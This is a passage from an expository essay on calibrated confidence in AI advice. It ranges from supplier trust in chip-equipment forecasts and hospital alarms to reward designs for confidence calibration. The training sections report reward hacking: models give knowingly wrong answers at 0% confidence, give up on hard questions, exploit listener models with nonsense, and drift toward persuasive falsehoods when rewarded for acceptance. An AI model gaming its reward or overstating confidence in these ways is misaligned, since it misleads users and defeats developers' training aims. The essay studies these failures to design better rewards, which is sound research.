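The clearest case of two sides responding to each other's record comes from the chip industry. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) studied 3,031 orders from September 1999 to July 2001 between one of the world's largest chip makers and 78 companies that built machines for it.

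The machines cost about $1.4 million on average and took months to build. To give suppliers a head start, the chip maker sent them forecasts of its needs as "soft orders" that it could postpone or cancel. It placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted the machine. A supplier that waited for the firm order would often deliver late, but one that started earlier might be left with an unwanted machine.

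The chip maker had a reason to order more machines than it expected to need, because an hour's delay in adding factory capacity could cost over $100,000, while cancelling a soft order cost it little. Suppliers who suspected this had a reason to ignore the forecasts. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm.

Terwiesch and colleagues measured the suppliers' response by how long they took to deliver after a firm order. They compared this time with the share of orders with that supplier that the chip maker had cancelled in the previous three months. They also compared it with how many months the chip maker had moved the delivery date, either in total for that order or on average for the supplier's other recent orders. They controlled for the machine's price, the type of technology, the requested delivery time and several other factors.

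Suppliers took longer to deliver when the chip maker had been unreliable. Each additional percentage point of cancellations was associated with an average of about 1.6 more days of waiting. The effect was much stronger when demand for equipment exceeded supply and suppliers had other customers to serve. By the study's estimates, if the chip maker had cancelled an extra 10% of its orders, the delivery rate for its outstanding machines would have been about 5% lower in slack periods and 25% lower in busy ones.

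Suppliers also penalized honest changes of mind. The expected wait for an order grew by about a quarter of a month for every month the chip maker had moved the delivery date, and by 0.16 months for each extra month of average changes to the supplier's other recent orders. Many of these revisions must have reflected real news about the market. Users could react the same way to an AI that revises its confidence as evidence comes in, if they take every revision as a sign that the earlier figure was worthless.

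The researchers found that the chip maker cancelled more soft orders with suppliers that had delivered late over the previous six months. Their estimate of the effect, 0.19, is a change in log-odds. It would raise the overall cancellation rate from 46.8% to about 51.5%, or by nearly five percentage points, but they misread it as a rise of 19 points for each week of lateness. It is also unclear whether the estimate is for a week's delay or a month's, since they report the average delay in months.

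Cancelled orders are only an indirect sign of inflated forecasts, because nobody outside the chip maker knew how many machines it expected to buy when it placed a soft order. It may have cancelled with slow suppliers because the machines would arrive too late to be useful, or it may have ordered extra from them as insurance. Suppliers may have been late because the changed dates disrupted their production, rather than because they distrusted the forecasts. Still, this pattern in real transactions worth millions of dollars is what a loop of mutual correction would produce.

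The study shows that each side's behaviour got worse after the other's did, but not whether the two effects together were strong enough to grow from round to round. In the loop model, they grow only if gh exceeds 1. The chip maker and its suppliers kept trading throughout, and suppliers still acted on some forecasts.

### Why long relationships can restore honesty

Terwiesch and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did. In a single round, the buyer inflates the forecast and the supplier ignores it. If they expect to deal with each other again, each risks losing the other's future cooperation by acting this way.

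Suppose a buyer gains 3 per quarter from honest forecasts, 5 from inflating a forecast while the supplier still believes it, and 1 per quarter once the supplier has stopped listening. After one inflated forecast, the supplier stops listening for good. If there is a 90% chance each quarter that the relationship will continue, honesty is worth 30 in total and inflation only 14, since the buyer gets 5 once and then 1 per quarter for as long as the relationship lasts. If the chance is 30%, inflation is worth more (5.4 versus 4.3), and at 50% the two are equal.

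The chip maker and its suppliers seem to have followed something like tit for tat, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when it doesn't. This is less harsh than ending all cooperation after one bad forecast, and it lets a relationship recover, but it is vulnerable to misunderstandings. If demand for chips falls and the buyer honestly cancels an order, a supplier that thinks the forecast was inflated will deliver the next machine late. The buyer then inflates its next forecast, and the supplier delays again. Neither side meant to start this, but the retaliation can continue indefinitely, without growing, unless one of them lets an offence pass.

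The chip maker later began giving suppliers some forecasts as ranges, which Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate with "between 5 and 10 tools this year." A range shows the supplier how uncertain the buyer is, and it lets the buyer later settle on seven tools without seeming to break its word. The study does not report whether deliveries improved.

An AI that states calibrated confidence is much like a buyer that gives honest ranges, but its relationship with users is usually different. Each supplier learned whether each soft order became firm, and could punish the chip maker by delivering late. A user may never learn whether an answer was right, and one user's distrust hardly affects a vendor with millions of customers. A hospital that renews its contract every year and records how well the aid performs can reward honesty more easily than someone who asks a chatbot one question about a mortgage.

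### Alarms that warn too often

An alarm has only one signal, so its designer cannot inflate a percentage but can make the alarm go off on weaker evidence. Doing so raises its sensitivity, the share of real cases that set it off, but lowers its specificity, the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent.

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients for a complication that 2% of them will develop. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the alarm goes off for 16 of the 20 patients with the complication and 49 of the 980 without it, so about 25% of alarms are real. After some missed cases, the hospital makes the alarm more sensitive, which raises its sensitivity to 95% but lowers its specificity to 80%. The alarm now detects 19 of the 20 cases but also produces 196 false alarms, and only 9% of alarms are real.

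How much this helps depends on how staff respond to alarms. The table assumes they respond in proportion to how often alarms are real, and includes a quieter and a louder setting for comparison.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Real cases detected (of 20) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Real cases detected and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 99% | 12 | 10 | 55% | 33% |
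| 80% and 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 20% |
| 95% and 80% | 19 | 196 | 9% | 8% |
| 99% and 60% | 20 | 392 | 5% | 5% |

Under this assumption, making the alarm more sensitive to catch more cases instead cuts the share of cases that staff act on from 20% to 8%. To act on the same share as before, staff would have to respond to about 21% of alarms, more than twice the share that are real. If the hospital responds to the additional missed cases by making the alarm still more sensitive, staff will catch even fewer.

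The hospital could avoid this mistake by recording why each case was missed. At the 95% setting, the alarm fails to detect one of the 20 patients, while staff ignore the alarm for about 17. The hospital could not distinguish these failures using only a count of missed cases, just as the vendor could not tell from its usage records whether doctors passed up suggestions because the confidence figures were too low or because the doctors no longer believed them.

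The result depends heavily on how staff are assumed to respond. If a rule required them to check every alarm, they would catch 95% of cases with the more sensitive setting, compared with 80% with the first. If they ignored any alarm that was less than 10% likely to be real, they would catch none with the more sensitive setting. Staff may also ignore alarms because they are busy. At ten minutes per check, checking every alarm would take about 11 hours with the first setting and about 36 with the more sensitive one.

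Responding to alarms in proportion to how often they are real is also not the best policy when all alarms look the same. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as making a needless check, staff should check every alarm that has more than about a 5% chance of being real. That includes alarms at the 9% setting, even though each one is probably false. When an alarm goes off less often, staff may instead take silence as proof that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias.

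Alarms most resemble AI advice when the AI gives no confidence figure, or nearly the same one every time, because users then have to judge every answer by the system's average record. The main difference is that people who respond to an alarm usually find out whether it was real, though those who have stopped responding no longer get that evidence and may not notice if the alarm improves. Alarm designers also have different motives from advisers paid for high estimates. A hospital that raises an alarm's sensitivity may want to protect patients and still end up with an alarm that protects fewer of them.

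### Rain forecasts that err on the wet side

A weather forecaster may have a similar reason to overstate a small chance of rain. People who get soaked after a dry forecast are likely to complain more than people who carried an umbrella for nothing. Suppose a forecaster says 20% whenever the true chance is 5%. This raises the forecaster's average Brier score penalty by 0.0225, but the forecaster may accept that in exchange for fewer complaints.

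This exaggerates the risk of rain without being overconfident. A forecaster who raises a 5% chance of rain to 20% also lowers the stated confidence in dry weather from 95% to 80%. An AI that overstates the chance of a rare disease would likewise understate the chance that the patient doesn't have it. To correct for this, users would have to mark down the chance of disease and trust the system's reassurance more, so a general habit of doubting the system would not help.

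Attentive listeners could in principle discover the exaggeration, since weather forecasts, unlike most advice, can be checked against a public outcome every day. If an honest forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 50 days, ten of those days should be wet on average, and the chance of three or fewer is less than 1%. With the exaggerating forecaster, two or three would typically be wet. But few people keep such a tally, and people probably remember the days of unexpected rain more easily than the many that stay dry.

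If people did learn to read a 20% forecast as 5%, some would leave their umbrellas at home again, and the forecaster would have a reason to say 35%. Umbrella use alone cannot show whether people discount forecasts this way, because someone who goes out without an umbrella after a 20% forecast may believe the figure and not mind a one-in-five chance of getting wet. Researchers would have to ask people how often they think it rains after such a forecast and compare their answers with the forecaster's record.

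## Training rewards that make honest confidence pay

AI developers can choose what to reward, unlike weather forecasters, who can't choose which mistakes the public complains about. To train a model to reason, developers commonly give it problems with known answers, such as maths questions, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This scoring ignores how confident the model says it is, so the model has no incentive to report its confidence honestly. A wild guess also scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

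### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

*Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues at MIT, subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time now gets the highest average reward by reporting 70% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
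|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A model could also become perfectly calibrated by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to zero. Under the combined reward, this strategy earns nothing. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. That is 0.49 at 70% and 0.64 at 80%, and it stays above zero even when p is small.

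In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, either on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs or on maths problems. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the reading questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested the model on similar questions and on five or six other question sets, covering subjects such as trivia and graduate-level science.

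| Training and test questions | Accuracy, rewarded for right answers only | Accuracy, with the Brier penalty | Calibration error, rewarded for right answers only | Calibration error, with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar test | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Reading, unfamiliar tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, similar test | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
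| Maths, unfamiliar tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The model rewarded only for being right stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its confidence figures were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the reading test, the model trained with the Brier penalty gave the right answer higher confidence in about 69% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

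The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence figure lowered its calibration error on the reading test only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

On unfamiliar questions, the model trained on reading questions was still underconfident in some areas and overconfident in others. It got 91% right on a test of everyday reasoning, with a calibration error of 0.30. With so few wrong answers, it had little room to be overconfident, so it must mostly have been underconfident. On a test of obscure facts, it got 12% right with a calibration error of 0.34, which must mostly have been overconfidence. If it was only underconfident on the first test and only overconfident on the second, its average confidence was about 61% on everyday reasoning and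 46% on obscure facts. That is a 15-point difference in confidence, compared with a 79-point difference in accuracy. A user who learned to discount the model's confidence on obscure facts would be wrong to do the same for everyday reasoning.

The benefit also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, the penalty lowered the error on the reading test only from 0.36 to 0.23. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a pattern that may explain this: reasoning models start training with their stated confidence bunched in a narrow range. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces during training, so a model that states about 95% every time will rarely learn that 70% would have received a higher reward. A preparatory round of training improved calibration under all five reward methods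 tested, without lowering accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was similarly bunched in Sánchez's audit, perhaps for the same reason.

### When giving up earns more than trying

A developer might double the Brier penalty to improve calibration. For any given answer, stating an honest confidence would still earn the most. But a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, for an honest attempt. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give up on hard questions.

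Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They give three conditions for a reward that prevents it:

- Higher stated confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers the reward for a wrong one.
- Whatever the chance of being right, stating that chance earns the most on average.
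- An honest model earns more on average when its answer is more likely to be right.

A reward that meets the first two conditions also meets the third exactly when, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier penalty of weight k, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k cannot exceed 1, the weight of correctness. Damani's reward is at this limit. Above it, a model scores higher by giving a knowingly wrong answer at 0% confidence whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k, which is 20% for k = 1.25 and 50% for k = 2.

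A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, fails the check at any weight because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. With a weight of 1, a model earns more reward by giving up than by trying when its chance of being right is below about 65%. Developers can avoid the problem by giving the penalty a small weight and capping stated confidence slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

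Tan and colleagues also show that the safe rewards work like a series of quizzes with different penalties for wrong answers. In each quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the chance of being right at which answering breaks even. When t is 70%, a wrong answer loses 2.33 points. Stating 70% confidence amounts to answering every quiz with a break-even point below 70% and leaving the others blank. If a model is 70% confident but states 90%, it also answers the quizzes with break-even points between 70% and 90%, where its expected score is negative.

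To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards, researchers trained small open models with several versions of the reward. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on reading questions with some of the sources removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
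| Logarithmic penalty, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is consistent with the model giving up mainly when it predicts it will fail. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of difficult maths problems but did almost no harm on another set, even on hard problems (31.9% right, compared with 32.3%). A developer who tested the reward only on that second set would have missed the flaw. Damani and colleagues had also found that a logarithmic penalty did little harm on their reading questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, although the same penalty made a model give up completely in a simple guessing game.

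Even a safe reward can favour one kind of error. The Brier penalty is the same for overstating confidence by 20 points as for understating it by 20, but Tan and colleagues constructed other safe rewards that penalise one less than the other. Honesty gets the highest reward under all of them, so the difference matters only if training stops short of the best possible confidence figures, as it usually does. In most of their tests, models trained with rewards that were lenient on overconfidence became more overconfident. A vendor that wanted a confident-sounding product could choose such a reward and still truthfully advertise that honesty gets the highest reward.

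### Adding confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions. Their models output separate confidence scores for the reasoning and the answer. Their reward is Damani's minus a further penalty, which grows with the squared gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and with the square of the reasoning score when the answer is wrong.

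After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16 on six unfamiliar tests, compared with 0.20 under Damani's reward. Its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0% under Damani's reward and 47.6% for a model rewarded only for right answers. But its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under either reward, the right answer had higher confidence in only about 54% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so calibration improved mostly because the general level of confidence was more suitable. With Qwen3-8B, the share of pairs rose from 66% to 69%, so its confidence became slightly more informative.

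The penalty on wrong answers produced the gain in calibration. Used alone, it lowered calibration error to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers alone left it at 0.21. The penalty on right answers improved accuracy more.

Using both penalties also weakens the guarantee that honest confidence gets the highest reward. Suppose each penalty has a strength of 0.5 and an answer is 70% likely to be right. Under the published formula, the model gets the highest reward by stating about 44% confidence in its reasoning and 63% in its answer. The penalty on wrong answers lowers its stated confidence in the reasoning, and the penalty on the gap between the two lowers its stated confidence in the answer as well. This may offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but a user who relied on the 63% figure would trust the answer slightly too little.

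### Repairing training on human ratings

All these rewards need an answer key, which developers usually lack when they train a chatbot on people's preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether overconfidence comes from the reward models that stand in for human raters. They used pairs of answers, one better than the other, and added random confidence scores that were either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without any confidence scores.

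Their first remedy retrains the reward model on the same kind of pairs. It learns to prefer high confidence on answers that raters liked and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone but removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the result:

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

When the model states 90% confidence, an answer gains 0.48 if it scores 0.6 above the recent average and loses 0.48 if it scores 0.6 below.

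They tested both remedies on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. When Llama answered everyday reasoning questions directly, its calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary training on human preferences. The error was 0.22 when some training prompts also requested a confidence score, which the biased reward model could reward. Retraining the reward model lowered the error to 0.12, and adjusting the reward lowered it to 0.05. Accuracy was 76% or 77% in every case.

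Neither remedy worked everywhere. Llama got about 10% of maths questions right when it had to answer without showing any reasoning. Even with the adjusted reward, its calibration error was 0.80, so its stated confidence averaged about 90%.

In these results, training on human preferences did not always damage calibration. Ordinary training lowered Llama's calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. A model that keeps stating 90% confidence becomes better calibrated if more of its answers are right. Training damaged calibration more consistently when its prompts asked for confidence scores and the biased reward model judged them.

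Neither remedy rewards the model for stating an exact probability. With the adjusted reward, the model earns the most by stating 100% confidence in any answer whose expected score is above average and 0% in any answer whose expected score is below it. The retrained reward model learns only whether confidence should be high or low. Both remedies also depend on raters' preferences. If raters like a convincing wrong answer, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, the training will reward the model for stating it confidently.

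Leng and colleagues extended the first remedy to a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.10.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes bringing outcomes back into this kind of training. It suggests penalizing the absolute gap between the outcome and the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. This would encourage the model to overstate its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 if the model states 70% and only 0.30 if it states 100%. Squaring the gap would fix that, but developers would still need to know which answers were right. As a substitute, the paper suggests using a model's agreement with itself or agreement among several models. Either would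 reward confidence in mistakes that the models make consistently.

### Confidence after an objection

A model that is calibrated when it first answers can become badly calibrated once the user objects. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small, older models factual questions, replied with persuasive messages drawn at random from a fixed set, and measured calibration at each turn. On trivia questions, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 0.22 on the first turn to 0.42 on the second. Calibration of stated confidence worsened in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

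Llama replaced right answers with wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence did not fall to match. This overconfidence did not come from models defending their answers more insistently. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a confidence figure from the probability of the model's wording. In nearly a quarter of the conversations where that figure rose, the model ended up replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

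To correct the figures, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the language model's internal state whether the model's latest answer was right. They trained the network to match accuracy at each turn separately, and its error on the second turn of the trivia questions was 0.02. A version trained to match accuracy across all turns together had an error of 0.21, because figures that are too low on one turn can cancel out figures that are too high on another. The network worked nearly as well on question sets it had not seen in training.

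The network does not change the confidence the language model states, so a developer would have to display the network's figure instead. That requires access to the model's internal state, which outside companies usually lack. Zhang and colleagues also used the network's estimates to steer the model towards wording the model had considered on the first turn. This kept the model's accuracy fairly stable under persuasion. The method might also make a model resist a user's specific, correct objection. The experiment could hardly test for this, because its messages came from a fixed set.

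The calibration rewards of Damani, Tan, and Lee and Lee could be extended to later turns, although their experiments scored only single answers. Suppose a model states 70% confidence, receives an objection that contains no new evidence, and raises its figure to 85%. If the developer scores only the first reply, the increase is not penalized. If the developer also applies the Brier penalty to the second reply, the increase raises that reply's penalty by 0.0225 on average. Training would have to include objections with and without new evidence, so that the model learns when to lower its confidence.

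### The part of the loop that training can reach

When a developer rewards a model only for correct answers and for confidence that matches outcomes, users' doubts do not affect the reward, so training does not encourage the model to overstate its confidence when users are sceptical. This protection is strongest in subjects like maths, where the developer can check the answers. Advice about a career or a legal dispute is hard to score, and the tests on unfamiliar questions suggest that good calibration carries over only partly.

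Later training that rewards a model for getting users to follow its advice, such as training on their ratings or on how often they accept suggestions, would restore some of the incentive to overstate confidence. A vendor could also leave an honest model unchanged and raise the confidence figures it shows users.

The loop model gives a rough idea of what honest training could achieve. In the earlier example, where each side makes 80% of its correction, a true probability of 70% ended up stated as 80%. If training also multiplied the log-odds by 1.25, the stated figure would settle at about 93%. Honest training would remove those extra 13 points, but not the 10 that the vendor adds to offset the user's remaining discount.

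## Training the AI against a model of its listener

A scoring rule can only grade the confidence a model states, but users also judge confidence from an answer's tone and detail, and they may read a stated 70% as 60%. A developer can instead grade the effect of the whole answer by training the model against a listener model, which predicts how a person would react. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a listener model to adjust displayed confidence figures, but it can also shape how a language model writes.

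Such training can teach a model to sound sure only when it is probably right, or to sound sure all the time, depending on what the reward counts as success.

### How LACIE works

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) applied the idea to 10,000 trivia questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model that is now old, answered each question ten times and expressed its confidence. This produced a mix of right and wrong answers with varying confidence.

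Another copy of Mistral-7B played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. The researchers told it to ignore what it knew about the subject. Because this didn't work well, they also deleted the answer itself from the text, leaving only the wording around it. They counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median, so about half passed.

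The researchers then ranked the four possible outcomes. A right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that it rejected tied for best. Rejecting a right answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst. They formed about 14,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question but differing in rank, and trained the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

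After training, the simulated listener was more likely to accept the right answer than the wrong one in 74% of pairs, up from 54%. Training that favored right answers but did not use the simulated listener reached only 58%.

Five people then judged answers that supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. On questions they couldn't answer themselves, they accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers and 17 of the trained model's 41, which is 47% fewer. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one.

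The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five judges. Much of it may also come from the trained model declining to answer, which it did for about 25% of questions in the automated test, up from less than 1%. At that rate, about 20 of its 78 replies to the human judges would have contained no answer to accept. Declining is still useful, and the model learned to do it even though none of its training examples declined to answer.

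The trained model also sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it gave its confidence as 100% and its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find this tone annoying.

### Rewarding good judgment or acceptance

The table compares two rewards that a developer could use with the same listener model. The separating reward follows LACIE's ranking, but the numbers are illustrative. The AI receives the acceptance reward whenever the listener accepts its answer.

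| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Separating: 1<br>Acceptance: 1 | Separating: 0<br>Acceptance: 0 |
| Answer is wrong | Separating: −1<br>Acceptance: 1 | Separating: 1<br>Acceptance: 0 |

The separating reward and the acceptance reward differ only for wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, the AI earns an average separating reward of 2p − 1 when it sounds sure enough for the listener to accept the answer, and 1 − p when it sounds unsure enough for the listener to reject it. Sounding sure therefore earns a higher separating reward only when p is above two thirds, but it always earns a higher acceptance reward.

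Suppose a model gives 60 answers that are each 90% likely to be right and 40 that are 30% likely. With the separating reward, it learns to sound confident only on the 60, and roughly 90% of its confident answers are right. With the acceptance reward, it sounds confident on all 100, and only 66% are right. Users who see the outcomes will learn to discount its confident wording, and the next round of training will favour even stronger wording.

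El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a reward that depended almost entirely on whether the listener accepted the message. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters who chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

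The effect on honesty varied. With the same training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. With another method, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, even though its pitches barely gained popularity. El and Zou measured false claims rather than stated confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence that rewarding acceptance inflates confidence.

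### Learning from real decisions

LACIE's listener was a language model playing a person. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead built their listener from 21,263 decisions by 2,452 volunteers, who judged whether short posts came from a person or an AI. Leading models wrote explanations that pointed out features to look for without giving a verdict. People who read these explanations were right only 51.3% of the time.

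The researchers fitted five small networks to these decisions and averaged their predictions to form a listener model, which correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions on texts not used to fit it. Because people given the same text and explanation often disagreed, even a perfect model of this kind would have reached only about 73%. The researchers then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write explanations that the listener model predicted would lead people to the right decision.

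In a new experiment with 693 people, these explanations raised estimated accuracy to 63.7%. When the researchers instead fitted the listener to decisions that Qwen made while playing a person, accuracy was 55.1%. Qwen had been right 76.4% of the time in that role, so its decisions were a poor guide to what would help people who did little better than chance. Training on an AI judge's preferences between explanations led to even lower accuracy, at 51.0%.

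The study shows that a language model can be a poor substitute for the people it is meant to represent. Because the explanations did not state confidence levels, the study does not establish whether a listener model built from real decisions would prevent the AI from overstating its confidence.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite a language model's answers without retraining the model. They treat a phrase such as "probably" as a range of probabilities that different readers might take from it, then reword the answer to convey a calibrated level of confidence. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those used to develop the method. If readers' interpretations changed, a developer could presumably update the ranges without retraining the model.

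### When the listener model is wrong

Training can exploit a listener model's mistakes. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a simulated listener could pick it out. When the speaker could use about 51,000 words and word fragments, the simulated listener picked the right picture 98% of the time, but a separately trained listener did so only 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the speaker's output matched the vocabulary of ordinary descriptions of the shapes.

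The listener was trained on normal descriptions, but it also interpreted nonsense with high confidence, and the speaker had found nonsense that happened to make the listener choose correctly. Averaging up to 30 listeners, each trained on different data, largely solved the problem. The listeners disagreed about unfamiliar messages, so nonsense no longer received a high reward, and the speaker's descriptions also worked with new listeners. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener did not help. Even with 30 listeners, only 48% of the speaker's output matched the ordinary vocabulary.

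Shu and colleagues also averaged five networks, but all five were trained on the same decisions and used the same underlying Qwen model, so they may share more mistakes than Wang's listeners did. Averaging cannot correct an error that every listener makes, such as giving confident wording more weight than real users do.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. It compares open models, none of them leading ones, with 50 people from a later experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Each model and person saw the opening of an AI's answer and had to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. The table shows how often they relied on it, averaged over five subject areas.

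| Wording | People | Mistral Small | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, such as "I'm certain it's" | 87% | 43% | 20% | 93% |
| Moderate, such as "I think it's" | 54% | 33% | 14% | 93% |
| Weak, such as "I'm not sure it's" | 9% | 11% | 1% | 77% |

Mistral 7B accepted answers far too rarely. A model trained to get it to accept right answers would need wording stronger than "I'm certain", which real people already trust. Phi accepted answers far too readily, and did so as often with "I think" as with "I'm certain", so training against it would give a model little incentive to use one phrase over the other.

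LACIE partly avoided this problem by setting the cut-off at the median, so that half of the answers passed however strict the listener was. But the human judges accepted 63 of the original model's 79 answers, which suggests they were more trusting than the simulated listener. This may be partly why they still accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model.

The harm depends on how the simulated listener differs from real users. Suppose a developer trains a model to state whatever confidence leads the simulated listener to believe the true chance that an answer is right. If that listener halves the log-odds of each stated figure but real users take figures at face value, the model will state 84% when the true chance is 70%, and users will believe it. If the simulated listener takes figures at face value but real users halve the log-odds, the model will state 70%, and users will read it as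 60% and leave good answers unused.

Testing the model on more simulated users may not reveal the error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulated customers volunteer details such as order numbers and use less accusatory language than real ones, which can make an AI look more capable than it is.

### Keeping the listener model up to date

A listener model that starts out accurate can soon become outdated. In about nine minutes, Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for most of an AI's overconfidence. Their initial sensitivity to stated confidence also varied widely, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so a single listener model would fit many newcomers badly.

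The volunteers in Shu's first experiment made about nine decisions each, so the listener model based on them mostly describes beginners. The researchers took four months to collect the decisions, long enough for regular users of a real product to have changed how they interpret its advice.

How often a developer needs to refit the listener model depends on how often users see outcomes. If users adapt over about 50 outcomes, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, the model could be out of date within a week for someone who sees ten a day. For someone who sees one a week, it might take a year. These are probably the shortest plausible times, because most real tasks are harder to learn from than the moving dots. Developers could also refit the model whenever its predictions start to fail. Comparing predicted and actual acceptance rates over about 200 recent decisions would usually reveal an error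 of ten percentage points.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) keeps the listener fixed and trains only the speaker, so that the listener cannot adapt to new uses of language that the speaker invents. A fixed listener could help words like "probably" keep their usual meaning, but it would not reflect real users' growing scepticism.

Refitting the listener model tracks users' scepticism, but it also makes that scepticism part of the training target. Suppose users have learned from inflated figures to read 93% as 70%. They would read an honest 70% as about 57%, so training against the refitted model would penalize the honest figure and reward the AI for continuing to state 93%. If users also have a residual discount, they will soon read 93% as less than 70%, and training after the next refit will reward a still higher figure. This is the loop model with g = 1, and it can happen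 even when the developer only wants users to believe the truth.

The separating reward does not prevent this, because it determines only which answers the listener should accept, and how confident those answers must sound depends on the listener model.

Developers can limit the increase by also rewarding the model for accuracy, whatever the listener believes. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) do something similar for explanations of an image classifier's decisions. They retrain the speaker and the listener in turn. They rank explanations partly by how well the listener can guess the classifier's decision from them and partly by whether their claims about the image are true.

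For stated confidence, a developer could train the model to minimize

a² + λ(a − d)²

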